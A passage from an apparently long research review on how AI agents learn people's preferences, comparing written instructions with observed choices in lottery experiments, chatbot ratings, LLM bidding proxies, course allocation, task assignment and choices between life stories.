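Explicit weights also make recommendations easier to explain and correct, whether or not they make them more accurate. An adviser using GUIDE can look up which dimensions put the recommended portfolio ahead of the runner-up. A developer can correct a faulty rule directly, instead of rewriting a prompt without knowing whether the change will work. A transcript allows neither, as GPT-4o's mistake about the email address illustrates. But clients may not notice when the weights are wrong, just as people in the weights-to-words film experiment preferred corrected profiles even though these predicted their choices no better.

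## Written instructions against observed choices: a lottery experiment

GUIDE's designers had to assume how much weight to give a sentence relative to a choice. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence directly. Ellis and Huang gave the same language model either a person's choices between lotteries or that person's written instructions, and counted how many of the person's later choices it predicted correctly.

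In the motivating example, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never thought to rule out. With a record of the traveller's past bookings, the agent might have chosen better.

### Thirteen choices and a paragraph

Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Next to each lottery they saw five summary figures, including its average payment and the chance of winning the top prize. They then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. The researchers gave no sample instructions, because people might have copied them. Participants also decided whether the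 AI should receive their choices or their instructions.

Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers did not tell them that they would use these choices to score the AI, since knowing this might have led them to follow their own instructions just to be consistent.

Everyone received $5 for finishing, and the bonus depended on the new questions. The researchers had four sets of answers to these questions: the model's predictions from the person's choices, its predictions from the instructions, its predictions from whichever of the two the person had selected, and the person's own answers. They picked one set at random, drew one question from it and played out the chosen lottery for real money. Bad instructions could therefore reduce a participant's bonus, though they had at most a one-in-two chance of affecting it. Participants earned $12 on average for 27 minutes.

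Ellis and Huang recruited American adults through Prolific, an online research platform, between February and April 2026, and 296 people finished. They excluded six whose instructions contained no information about their preferences (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text they might not have written themselves, which left 267. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which reasoned about each pair of lotteries before answering.

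Two of the 13 questions in each set were easy, because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with more possible outcomes and similar average payments. The other six tested whether people follow expected utility theory, the theory behind the standard gamble. It values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose Ana prefers $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4. She then chooses between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Both probabilities are a quarter of what they were, so the theory implies that she should still choose the $3. Many people switch to the $4, a reversal known as the common ratio effect. In the common consequence effect, people switch when the researcher removes a chance of winning that both lotteries shared. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to such reversals in 1953. The experiment also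 counted reversals in the opposite direction.

### How well each kind of evidence predicted

| Basis for predicting the new choices | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude, with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude, with two of the person's choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Claude, with the person's instructions | 71% |
| Claude, with instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
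| Claude, with the 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The advantage of choices over instructions appeared in all three kinds of question and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But it is small, at less than half a question out of 13. Compared with no information, a short paragraph of instructions raised the match rate by 6 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 9-point gain from 13 choices.

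On the easy questions, Claude matched 99% of people's answers when given their observed choices and 95% when given their written instructions. Answering these questions correctly should require almost no knowledge of the person, so some instructions probably led Claude away from the obvious answer. The match rates were 70% with choices and 66% with instructions on the questions that tested expected utility theory, and 69% and 66% on the hard ones.

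Two choices gave predictions as accurate as the written instructions did, if the choices came from the hard questions or from those that tested the theory. Two choices from the easy questions were not enough, as expected, since nearly everyone answers those the same way. Each further choice improved the predictions by less than the one before. Ellis and Huang conclude that collecting a few well-chosen decisions is a practical alternative to asking for instructions, which seems right for decisions this quick.

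The economic model in the last row gives an amount of money x the utility

U(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

where ρ measures aversion to risk. With ρ = 0, Ana only cares about the average payment, so she prefers an 80% chance of $4, worth $3.20 on average, to a certain $3. With ρ = 0.5, the certain $3 has a utility of 3.46 and the gamble 3.20, so she takes the $3. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference in expected utility into a probability of choosing each lottery. The researchers fitted this model to each person's 13 choices separately.

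Its 75% is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. So Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as a standard method would. Ellis and Huang got similar results with cumulative prospect theory, a more flexible model that allows for reversals like Ana's. No question in the second set exactly repeated one from the first, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would have given the same answer twice. That makes it harder to tell how close any of these figures is to the best possible.

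### Why the instructions did worse

The instructions may have contained too little information, or Claude may have used written information poorly. To find out which, the researchers had Claude write instructions for each participant from the same 13 choices, with the same guidance on what to write. A fresh copy of Claude predicted the new choices from this text alone and got 73% right, about as many as when it worked from the choices themselves. Text can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, and the participants had those choices in front of them as they wrote.

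Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the participants' instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. Participants seem to have described what they look for in a lottery, such as the highest prize. An agent can't tell from that what to do when the highest prize has a low chance of being won.

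Ellis and Huang attribute the gap largely to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. The result supports this, but lack of effort could also explain the gap. Someone earning $12 for the whole experiment had only a modest incentive to write a page about lotteries. Follow-up questions like GATE's might have elicited more from the same people.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They used the cosine between embeddings to measure how similar each person's instructions were to the ones Claude wrote for that person. More similar instructions led to more similar predictions, and to a smaller gap between the match rates for choices and instructions. But similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in how often the predictions agreed and 1% of the variation in the gap, and the link with the gap missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper's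 introduction claims that the gap essentially closes as similarity rises, but the fitted line offers little support for this. The gap is still about 8 points when the two texts have a similarity of 1, although chance alone would produce some gap because the researchers ignored its direction.

The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The main results were similar, except that GPT's own instructions gave a match rate of only 71%, no better than the participants' instructions. With Claude's instructions, GPT's match rate rose to 74%. Claude's instructions were therefore useful to a different model too, and did not work only as private shorthand. But a developer can't assume that every capable model will summarise a person's choices without losing much of the information.

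### Differences between people

Choices gave better predictions than instructions for 46% of participants and worse ones for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. These percentages may overstate how much people differ, because each person's result rests on very few questions. Claude's two sets of predictions disagreed on 25% of questions, or about three of the 13 for a typical person. Each question had two options, so when the predictions disagreed, exactly one was right. The overall advantage of choices, 3.4 points before rounding, therefore implies that the prediction from choices was right in about 57% of disagreements. At that rate, instructions would often give better predictions for a particular person by chance.

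Comparing participants by their number of reversals is more informative. Each participant could show up to four in the first set of questions. A quarter showed none, and for them choices had no significant advantage. With each additional reversal, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. For participants with all four, choices were ahead by about 7 points.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from expected utility theory have preferences with more dimensions. While someone who follows the theory only has to explain how much extra money matters to her, someone who doesn't may also have to explain how she treats probabilities. Few people could do that, but her choices reflect both without any explanation.

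This would be an important result for complex preferences in general, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. A person who tossed a coin for every question would show two of the four reversals on average. Such a person would be hard to predict from choices and would probably write poor instructions too. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for characteristics measured at the end of the experiment, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Choices also had a smaller advantage among more patient people and those more comfortable with AI, who may have written better instructions.

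Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% let the version of the AI that predicted them better decide for them, which is not significantly different from guessing. That figure is a partly unfair measure of their judgment, since a few questions determined which version was better. Stronger evidence comes from what they expected. The researchers asked them to guess how many of the 13 choices each version would get right, and paid 25 cents for each correct guess. Those who selected the version based on their written instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who selected the version based on their observed choices were right on average about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference. So a company that lets users pick between the two methods can't count on them to pick the more accurate one.

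### When instructions and choices conflict

An assistant that knows its user will often have both written instructions and a record of the user's choices. Ellis and Huang gave each model both together and examined the questions on which the two had separately led to different predictions. Claude's prediction matched the one based on the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT's did 49% of the time.

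The researchers connect this to differences in training. In their view, Claude gives priority to a user's stated goals because Anthropic trains it partly on written principles, while OpenAI relies on human comparisons of answers. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways. Still, the result shows that an agent could make different decisions for the same person, with the same history and instructions, depending on which company's model it runs on.

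Claude favoured the slightly less accurate of the two kinds of evidence. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent is for. If Ana knows that she gambles too readily, she may write instructions that are more cautious than her past choices. An agent that follows them does what she asked, but the experiment would count this as an error whenever she gambled again. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that such cases make it unclear what a person's true preferences are. These cases are probably rare in lotteries for a few dollars.

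### Why lotteries favour choices

A lottery has only prizes and probabilities, and the economic model predicted people's choices well with essentially one number for each person's attitude to risk. A handful of choices can be enough to estimate that number. The new questions also closely resembled the old ones. Some repeated an earlier question with prizes ten times as large, and others changed the amounts or probabilities. Instructions should have a larger advantage when the new decisions are unlike the old ones, because a general statement can apply to situations the person has never faced.

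With more dimensions, either written instructions or observed choices could work better. Describing everything that matters becomes harder, as Ellis and Huang point out, but inferring it also takes many more choices, as with the ten attributes of Ana's flat.

Recommender systems offer some evidence from a domain with more dimensions. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of representing what a user likes: a table of which users interacted with which items, a free-form text describing the user's preferences, and a short set of named features that a language model extracted from the text. When there was little history, predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering, which recommends items that similar users liked, and they remained competitive as the history grew. The short set of features kept most of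 the text's predictive value, and combining all three representations worked best. The findings are preliminary, since the researchers presented them at a 2026 ICLR workshop, *AI for Mechanism Design and Strategic Decision Making*, that welcomed ongoing work.

The methods that used choices were very different, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the lottery result. Collaborative filtering uses only the pattern of who liked what, so it can infer little from a short history. Claude could interpret two choices between lotteries using what it had already learned about how people handle risk. A fairer comparison would give a language model the user's history and the item descriptions.

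The source of the text also matters. *SteerEval* (2026) reviews earlier recommenders that work from text profiles and reports that most are about as accurate as other systems and sometimes better, perhaps especially for new users. But in most of this work, researchers extracted keywords from reviews or had a language model write a profile from the user's history, instead of having users write their own. Such profiles resemble the instructions that Claude wrote from people's choices, so we can't learn much from their success about how well people describe themselves.

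Summaries also don't always preserve as much as Claude's did. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) had two small language models turn people's reviews of individual items into general descriptions of their preferences. The descriptions predicted ratings less well than the original reviews. A larger model might have lost less information, but a person's taste in products is probably also harder to summarize than their attitude to risk.

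### What people say they value in a chatbot's answers

Chatbot answers also differ in many ways at once, and researchers have compared what people said they valued in them with how they later rated them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, the international survey on which personal reward models had given no reliable benefit. Participants first used sliders to show how important qualities such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness were to them in an AI's answers. They then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each, up to four chatbots answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models, all from late 2023.

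The researchers measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were meant to correspond to qualities in the survey. For example, they measured relevance by the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the participant's message, and safety by counting phrases that express caution. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, formatting and refusals.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average. Relevance was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher, and lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher. Language typical of refusals was associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

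On average across the seven qualities, the researchers found no effect of the priority people gave a quality on how much they rewarded signs of it in an answer, such as cautious phrases for safety. This doesn't establish that people don't know what they want. Cautious phrases had almost no connection with how safe people judged an answer to be, so they were a poor measure of what people meant by safety.

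Chen and colleagues also measured each chatbot's reputation, meaning how other participants had rated it on each quality. People who gave a quality a higher priority did favour chatbots with a better reputation for it. The effect was 0.93 points for each standard deviation of priority and of reputation, and it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. So people's stated priorities were connected to what they rewarded, at the level of general impressions. The researchers had planned this analysis as a secondary check. But a chatbot's reputation is an average over many answers, so it would be good to confirm the result with ratings of individual answers.

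Participants' priorities for general qualities did not predict how much they cared about length, but their specific requests did. In comments written after each conversation, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The true numbers of requests are probably much higher, because an independent person's reading of a sample of the comments implied that the automatic rules had found only about a fifth of the requests.

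The researchers then predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model trained on other participants, with no information about that person, was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how much various additions changed this accuracy.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add slider priorities, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Add slider priorities, linked to other people's impressions | +0.02 |
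| Add comments on the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Use a better model of people in general | +1.11 |

Neither people's statements nor their ratings of other answers helped much. A typical participant rated about 20 answers, whereas just 13 choices between lotteries had raised accuracy by 9 points. Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The starting accuracy of 65% for lotteries came from Claude without any information, rather than from a model trained on other participants, so some of the 9 points may reflect how people in general choose between these lotteries.

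The number of dimensions probably explains much of the rest. Chen and colleagues found that people differed in stable ways, most of all in how much they rewarded length, but that a few conversations were not enough to measure each person's preferences. When they estimated a person's weights separately from each half of the conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The correlations were just as low in simulations with real differences of the size they had found. Even when they doubled those differences, no correlation rose above about 0.13. A system would therefore need a much longer history than six conversations to learn such weights from ratings alone.

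## From a written description to values for thousands of options: auctions, courses and jobs

An auction house selling several items at once, or a university assigning places on courses, may need to know how much each person values every possible combination. Twenty items can form 1,048,576 bundles (2^20, counting the empty one), and a student who takes 5 courses out of 20 has 15,504 possible schedules. Adding up the values of individual items or courses often gives the wrong answer, because a stylus is of little use without a tablet and two courses may cover the same material. In several recent systems, a language model supplies the missing values from a person's own description of their preferences, and a formal procedure then uses those values to decide who gets what.

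### Bidding for someone who has said very little

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, designed such a system for auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that asks about her preferences and bids for her. Her bid lists values for some bundles, and any other bundle gets the value of the most valuable listed bundle it contains. Suppose Ana's bid lists a stylus at €100 and a tablet with a stylus at €700. Adding headphones to the tablet and stylus leaves the value at €700, and the tablet alone counts as worthless until her proxy lists it.

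In each round, the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value under the current bids and sets prices to match. Each proxy then finds out whether its bidder would prefer a different bundle at those prices and, if so, revises her bid. The auction ends when no bidder wants to switch.

The classical proxy, the baseline, starts with an empty list. Suppose Ana would rather have the tablet, stylus and headphones than what the auctioneer offers her. The proxy asks what that bundle is worth to her, and she says €700. It then asks what the bundle is worth without each item in turn. Removing the headphones leaves the value at €700, so the proxy drops them. Removing either the stylus or the tablet lowers the value, so the proxy keeps both and lists the pair at €700. This method eventually learns Ana's values exactly, but this one entry took four questions.

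Huang and colleagues added a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to this process in stages. Letting the model choose the structured questions made hardly any difference. Like the classical proxy, this version needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency, meaning that the bidders together received bundles worth 75% of the best possible total. When the model also estimated the values of bundles it had not asked about, four interactions were enough. When it also began with one open-ended question, two were enough, which is the basis for the claim of five times fewer queries.

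An open-ended question can elicit a lot of information in one interaction. In the published examples, the proxies ask bidders for their maximum bid as well as their tastes, and one bidder replies with one price for a single jar of jam and another for two jars together.

The model's estimates can also be too high, and a winner pays the full amount of her bid, so the proxy enters each estimate at 75% of its value. A hybrid version switches to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually shrinks the remaining estimates to zero. It eventually reaches the best allocation, but takes about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly. The language model seems useful for approximating those values quickly, but not much help in learning them exactly.

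Huang and colleagues simulated all 27 bidders with the same model that ran the proxies. The bidders competed in groups of three for six items, such as jams or e-scooters. Six items form only 64 bundles, few enough for the model to estimate the value of each one separately. With 20 items, it would have to make over a million estimates per bidder, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works at the scale where people need it most.

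### One text and three hundred comparisons

A cheaper approach is to have the language model judge a few hundred pairs of options and train a small neural network to value the rest. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Course Match, a system that business schools including Wharton and Columbia use to assign places on courses. Students enter a value for each course and can adjust the value of pairs of courses. In an earlier laboratory study, students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes seemed to make obvious mistakes when entering values. An improved version therefore also asks each student to compare pairs of schedules.

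In the new system, the student still fills in the form, but she writes one description instead of answering comparisons. She might say that she wants a day off, prefers laboratory sessions in the morning, and needs course D or E but not both. The language model then answers about 300 comparisons for her. The system picks the comparisons with a form of Thompson sampling, the method that PEBOL used. Before choosing a schedule, the model has to list the courses in both schedules, check them against the description, and look for courses that complement or duplicate each other. These steps raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 72%.

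That still leaves more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The usual loss, −log p for an answer that the network gave a probability of p, has no upper limit, so one badly wrong answer can have a large effect. Soumalias and colleagues used a loss that tolerates errors better:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, an answer that the network considered only 1% likely has a loss of 1.8 instead of 4.6, and no answer can have a loss above 2. With this change, the average student's schedule was worth 19.3% more to her than the one she would have received from her form alone. With the ordinary loss, the gain was 8.3%. Using ChatGPT to answer the comparisons raised the gain to between 20% and 22%. For comparison, the older system gained 14.2% when students answered 20 comparisons themselves.

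The researchers also proved that the student's true value function minimises the loss whenever the model is right more than half the time. In practice, being right slightly more than half the time was not enough to improve schedules. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with artificial ones that were right 55% of the time, students received schedules worth 14% less than those based on their forms alone. At 60% accuracy, the gain was only 4%. At 70%, it was 26.5%, more than the language model achieved at 72%. That difference could be partly chance, but the model's mistakes, unlike the artificial ones, are probably not independent of one another. The model was weaker at numerical trade-offs, so it may have repeated the same kind of mistake many times.

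These students were simulated too, by a simulator that reproduces the error rates of real students in the laboratory study. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, wrote their descriptions from tables of numerical values. Every course had unlimited places, so the experiment tests how well the system learns one student's preferences without competition for places. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on their forms, the gain fell to 4% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting mistakes on the forms.

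### Real people and fifty tasks

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested a similar idea on people. They asked 781 workers on Prolific to write guidance for a friend who would pick tasks for them. One wanted to avoid tasks involving a webcam, and another wanted nothing about animals after seeing upsetting material in an earlier task. Participants then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes. Finally, each applied for one task, knowing others might want it too.

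A language model turned each description into utilities by answering standard gamble questions on the person's behalf. The best outcome in each gamble was the person's own top-ranked task, with a utility of 1, and the worst was the task the model judged to fit the description least, with a utility of 0.

The model's rankings agreed with participants' own much better than chance. But participants' rankings were a poor standard, because people mostly arranged their favourites and left the rest where they were. The minimum number of moves needed to turn the initial random order into a participant's final list averaged 19, compared with 39 for a completely new order. The model agreed more closely with participants who had moved more tasks. Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was better than the overall agreement suggests. This is plausible, but these participants may also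 have written more careful descriptions.

The researchers then simulated job markets of 50 people each and assigned tasks by three procedures:

- In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, and each gets the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- In the Hylland–Zeckhauser procedure, everyone has the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks, with higher prices for popular ones. This used the model's utilities.
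- In the job application game, each person gets the task they applied for, unless someone else who applied for it wins a random draw.

The second procedure needs cardinal information because Ana's ranking doesn't determine whether she would rather have her second choice for certain or an even chance of her best or worst task. The even chance has a utility of 0.5, so she would prefer it if her second choice had a utility of 0.4 but not if it had a utility of 0.6.

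Each participant belonged to two markets: a crowded one, where people had similar rankings and many wanted the same tasks, and an uncrowded one, where rankings were very different. Two days later, 704 participants returned. Each saw the tasks that the three procedures had assigned to them in one of their markets, without knowing which procedure had assigned which task, and picked one. In the uncrowded markets, about 45% picked the task from the job application game and 35% the one from serial dictatorship, leaving about a fifth for the procedure that used the model's utilities. In the crowded markets, that procedure's share rose substantially, and the job application game's share fell to around 30%.

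When competition was high, participants most often picked the task from serial dictatorship, which used their own rankings, although the paper's abstract says they preferred the matches based on the language model. The rise in the share who picked the language model's match is also hard to interpret, because the procedures differed both in how they assigned tasks and in where their information came from. Running the Hylland–Zeckhauser procedure on utilities from another source would have separated the two effects. Participants whose job application failed also had one fewer task to choose from, which must have happened more often in crowded markets. The experiment shows that a short text contains enough information to produce assignments that many people pick over the alternatives, but not that the text is better than a half-sorted ranking.

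### A formula or a tournament

When nobody else is competing for the options, the system only has to find one person's favourite. LISTEN, a framework that applies an expert's written priorities to a whole collection, finds it by either refining a utility formula or running a tournament. Jovine and colleagues compared the two methods using the priorities and rankings of one real expert in each domain.

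A computer can use the formula to score any number of options with very little computation. When the language model revises the weights, it also uses details of the winner that are not numbers. The formula worked well for headphones and for a professor's flights, but badly for a student's flights from Chicago to New York. The tournament was more reliable and did better in every task than both random selection and a simple average of the scores. However, it can only find the best option if that option is in one of the random batches.

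Firm requirements are difficult for a weighted sum, as they were for GUIDE. When the researchers added a strict budget and required features to the headphones description, the formula's results got much worse and the tournament's did not. Yet the formula also gave the best result of any method on exam timetables, where random formulas almost never picked the expert's favourite. The researchers suggest that repeated criticism of the winner can make up for a poor formula. Their follow-up test is another reason for caution about this result, because removing the expert's priorities from the prompt made almost no difference for timetables. It is easy to guess without them that students should not have two exams at once. The written priorities helped a lot for headphones, where tastes vary more.

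### Combinations that the description does not cover

Most descriptions give some information about ordinary options but none about unusual combinations. In the auction experiment, for example, the description of Cecilia, a simulated digital artist, values a tablet at $600 and the latest stylus at $120 but gives no value for an older stylus. When asked to value the tablet with the older stylus, the language model estimated $80 for the stylus, added this to the $600, and then took 10% off the total because the stylus was not the latest one. The result was $612, so the older stylus added only $12 to the value of the tablet.

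The model had counted the same disadvantage twice. But nothing in the description rules out $612, and the researchers treated the model's values as the bidder's true values. A proxy that ran on the same model and filled gaps in the same way would therefore look accurate. As a check, Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash value bundles from the same descriptions. Its values were broadly similar, but a real artist might still disagree with both models.

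It would therefore make sense to distinguish values the person has stated from values the model has guessed, as the hybrid proxy does. It uses guesses to get close to a good allocation, then replaces the guesses with the person's answers for the bundles that affect the result.

### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

The Hylland–Zeckhauser utilities run from 0 to 1 for everyone. Suppose Ana slightly prefers puzzles to surveys, while Ben can't do puzzles because they need a webcam. If these are the best and worst tasks for both of them, the difference in utility is 1 for each person. Adding up these utilities treats the two differences as equally important, which the standard gamble doesn't justify.

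The procedure avoids the problem by giving everyone the same budget, so doubling all of Ana's utilities would not change what she buys. Course Match also gives students nearly equal budgets, so each of a student's values only has to be right relative to that student's other values. But Rusak and colleagues also claim that the procedure increases overall welfare in crowded markets, and they measure this with the model's utilities. That claim requires a common scale across people, and it is partly circular because the procedure used the same utilities to assign the tasks.

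Auctions use money as the common scale, which gives more weight to people who have more of it. The proxies add a smaller distortion by entering guesses at 75% of the guessed value. If Ana's proxy correctly guesses that an item is worth €100 to her, it bids €75, and Ben can win with a stated value of €80. Later rounds should correct this once the proxy asks Ana directly, but the auction may stop before then.

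### Describing yourself strategically

Ana may also have a reason to mislead the system. A winner in Huang and colleagues' auction pays the amount of her bid, so Ana could tell her proxy that the tablet and stylus are worth €500 to her instead of €700, and save €200 if she still won. The researchers assume that bidders tell the truth and leave strategic behaviour to future work. They suggest that free text may discourage manipulation because it is hard even to define a profitable lie. That may be true of a paragraph about someone's artistic ambitions, but their proxies also ask for maximum bids, which people know how to understate.

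In serial dictatorship nobody can gain by lying. But economists have proved that when people receive bundles, any procedure that makes lying pointless and leaves no room for improving everyone's position must be a kind of dictatorship, in which some people choose before others. Soumalias and colleagues explain that Course Match avoids this by giving up a little of both properties.

Another option is to trust statements less when they conflict with behaviour. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns an opponent's remarks, such as a claim that one issue matters more than another, into evidence about the opponent's preferences. The system assumes that the remarks are broadly true, which is risky in a negotiation. For future versions, the paper proposes a reliability parameter that would reduce the weight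 of remarks that don't fit the opponent's offers.

### Why simpler forms may not help

People misreport their preferences even when honesty is in their own interest. Hakimov and Khanna (2025), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, studied this with 810 students at Wuhan University, without using a language model. Each student received a calculator and a formula that scored 27 university programmes by university, field and tuition fee. The researchers therefore knew each student's correct ranking, which they could not have known if students had ranked programmes by their own tastes. Some formulas ranked programmes by university first, then field, then fee. Others added the three attributes with similar weights, and the rest included an interaction between university and fee.

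Most groups reported their preferences to a serial dictatorship. One group instead earned money for ranking the programmes accurately. The table shows how often students got the best programme still available at their turn. For the group paid for accuracy, the assignments were simulated.

| What students reported | University first | Additive | With interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, paid for accuracy | 92% | 68% | 70% | 77% |
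| Full ranking | 64% | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| A ranking and a weight for each attribute | 58% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| A ranking for each attribute, university always first | 65% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| One choice when their turn came | 92% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

The first two groups did the same task, and an honest ranking was the best strategy for both. The 21-point gap therefore suggests that many students misunderstood their incentives and tried to do better by ranking dishonestly. Exam marks determined the order of turns, and students with middling marks made the most mistakes. A system that accepts written descriptions would probably have the same problem, since someone who hides an ambitious first choice in a ranking can also leave it out of a paragraph.

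Ranking three universities, three fields and three fees is much less work than ranking 27 programmes, but it produced worse results overall. These forms can't express every preference, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the worse results, because the form that always put the university first had no significant advantage even for students whose formula had that structure. Most Chinese provinces use a similar format for real university admissions.

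Choosing one programme at a time worked best. It was more effective than paying students for accuracy in a full ranking, so better incentives can't be the whole explanation. The advantage came from having fewer options to consider. When more than 25 programmes were left, students making a single choice were less accurate than the paid students were about their top choice.

A written description avoids the restrictions of a form, but the system may bring them back when it converts the text into a weighted sum. These results also suggest that a language model could use the description to reduce thousands of options to a handful and let the person choose from those. Mistakes about unusual combinations would then matter less, as long as the best option stayed on the list. Rusak and colleagues came close to this in their follow-up, where they asked people to pick from three tasks, but they used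 the choice to evaluate the assignments, not to make them.

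## What a model knows about people in general: the life-story experiment

When a description leaves something out, the language models in the auction and course systems guess. If the person has said nothing relevant, the guess has to come from what the model has learned about people in general. Abdel Haq and colleagues measured how good that general knowledge is for choices with many dimensions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories they had given a large sample of Americans, told it nothing about any respondent, and compared its choices with the respondents' choices.

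### Twenty-eight lives in thousands of versions

A research assistant wrote the 28 stories, half about women and half about men, by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. Each story covers a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. The paper's sample story is about Mia, who tours the South with her brothers' folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. This story is not one of the 28, because the researchers wanted to keep those off the internet while they collected data.

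The researchers then randomised five attributes. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and year of death from 2000 to 2019. Household income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of the typical income for the person's occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story had an extra sentence about hardship at work, and in a quarter, one had an extra passage about good health. The two people in each pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by at most a factor of five. This produced 21,270 distinct pairs.

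Respondents on Prolific read six pairs in spring 2025 and said which life they would prefer for themselves. Many returned four weeks later to read six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on any pair or failed checks for AI use. The AI checks matter because answers from a chatbot would make people look more like GPT-5.4 than they are. The final data contain 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. These are stated preferences, since nobody can receive the life they pick.

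Researchers can use people's choices between whole lives to estimate the value of a longer life, instead of inferring it from wages in dangerous jobs. As Luttmer (2024) points out in *Living Large or Long?*, these choices can also show how that value varies across a representative population.

A language model could match such preferences by repeating published estimates, so the researchers queried GPT-5.4 before anyone had published the results of the human survey. The survey's public registration, *Living Large or Long* (2025), can't have revealed the results because it dates from March 2025, when data collection was only starting. GPT-5.4 therefore can't have memorised these particular answers, but it may have drawn on decades of other research on what people would give up for a longer life, which its training text very probably included.

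The researchers told GPT-5.4 in the prompt that it was an adult American. For every pair, they collected one choice it made directly, as a single letter, and one it made after reasoning.

### Better than a stranger

GPT-5.4's direct choices had a correlation of 0.33 with a respondent's choices, and its reasoned choices had a correlation of 0.36. The correlation between two respondents' choices was 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a respondent about 66% of the time with direct choices and 68% with reasoned ones.

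Predicting better than one stranger is fairly easy, because a stranger has unusual tastes and sometimes answers carelessly. Averaging several strangers' answers would cancel much of that out. If any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.22, the average of four people's answers has a correlation of about 0.34 with a fifth person's, and the average of five has a correlation of about 0.36 with a sixth's. So a direct choice by GPT-5.4 is about as informative as the answers of three or four strangers, and a reasoned choice is about as informative as the answers of five. The model's choices are still useful, since finding five people who have read the same two stories is slow and expensive.

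### From a correlation to a majority-following rate

Abdel Haq and colleagues also wanted to know how often GPT-5.4 identifies the life that most people prefer. The correlation doesn't show this directly, because careless answers and real disagreement both lower it. The researchers therefore estimated the two effects separately.

The first step uses test–retest consistency. Suppose a person follows a settled preference most of the time and answers at random in a share r of cases. Her two answers to the same question are related only if neither was random, so their correlation is (1 − r)². For people the correlation was 0.489, which gives

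r = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30

For GPT-5.4's direct choices, the correlation was 0.832 and r is 0.09. With reasoning, r is 0.06.

The second step estimates how much people disagree. The lead for a pair of stories is the share of people who truly prefer the more popular life minus the share who truly prefer the other. A lead of 0 means an even split, and a lead of 1 means that everyone agrees. The correlation between two different people is (1 − r)² times the average squared lead, so the average squared lead is 0.217 / 0.489, or 0.44. Calculating the average lead from this requires an assumption about how leads vary between pairs. The researchers assumed a symmetric beta distribution, a standard family of bell- or U-shaped curves, and found an average lead of 0.59, which corresponds to a typical split of 80% to 20%.

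These figures give the highest correlation that GPT-5.4 could reach if it always identified the majority's preference but still answered at random 9% of the time:

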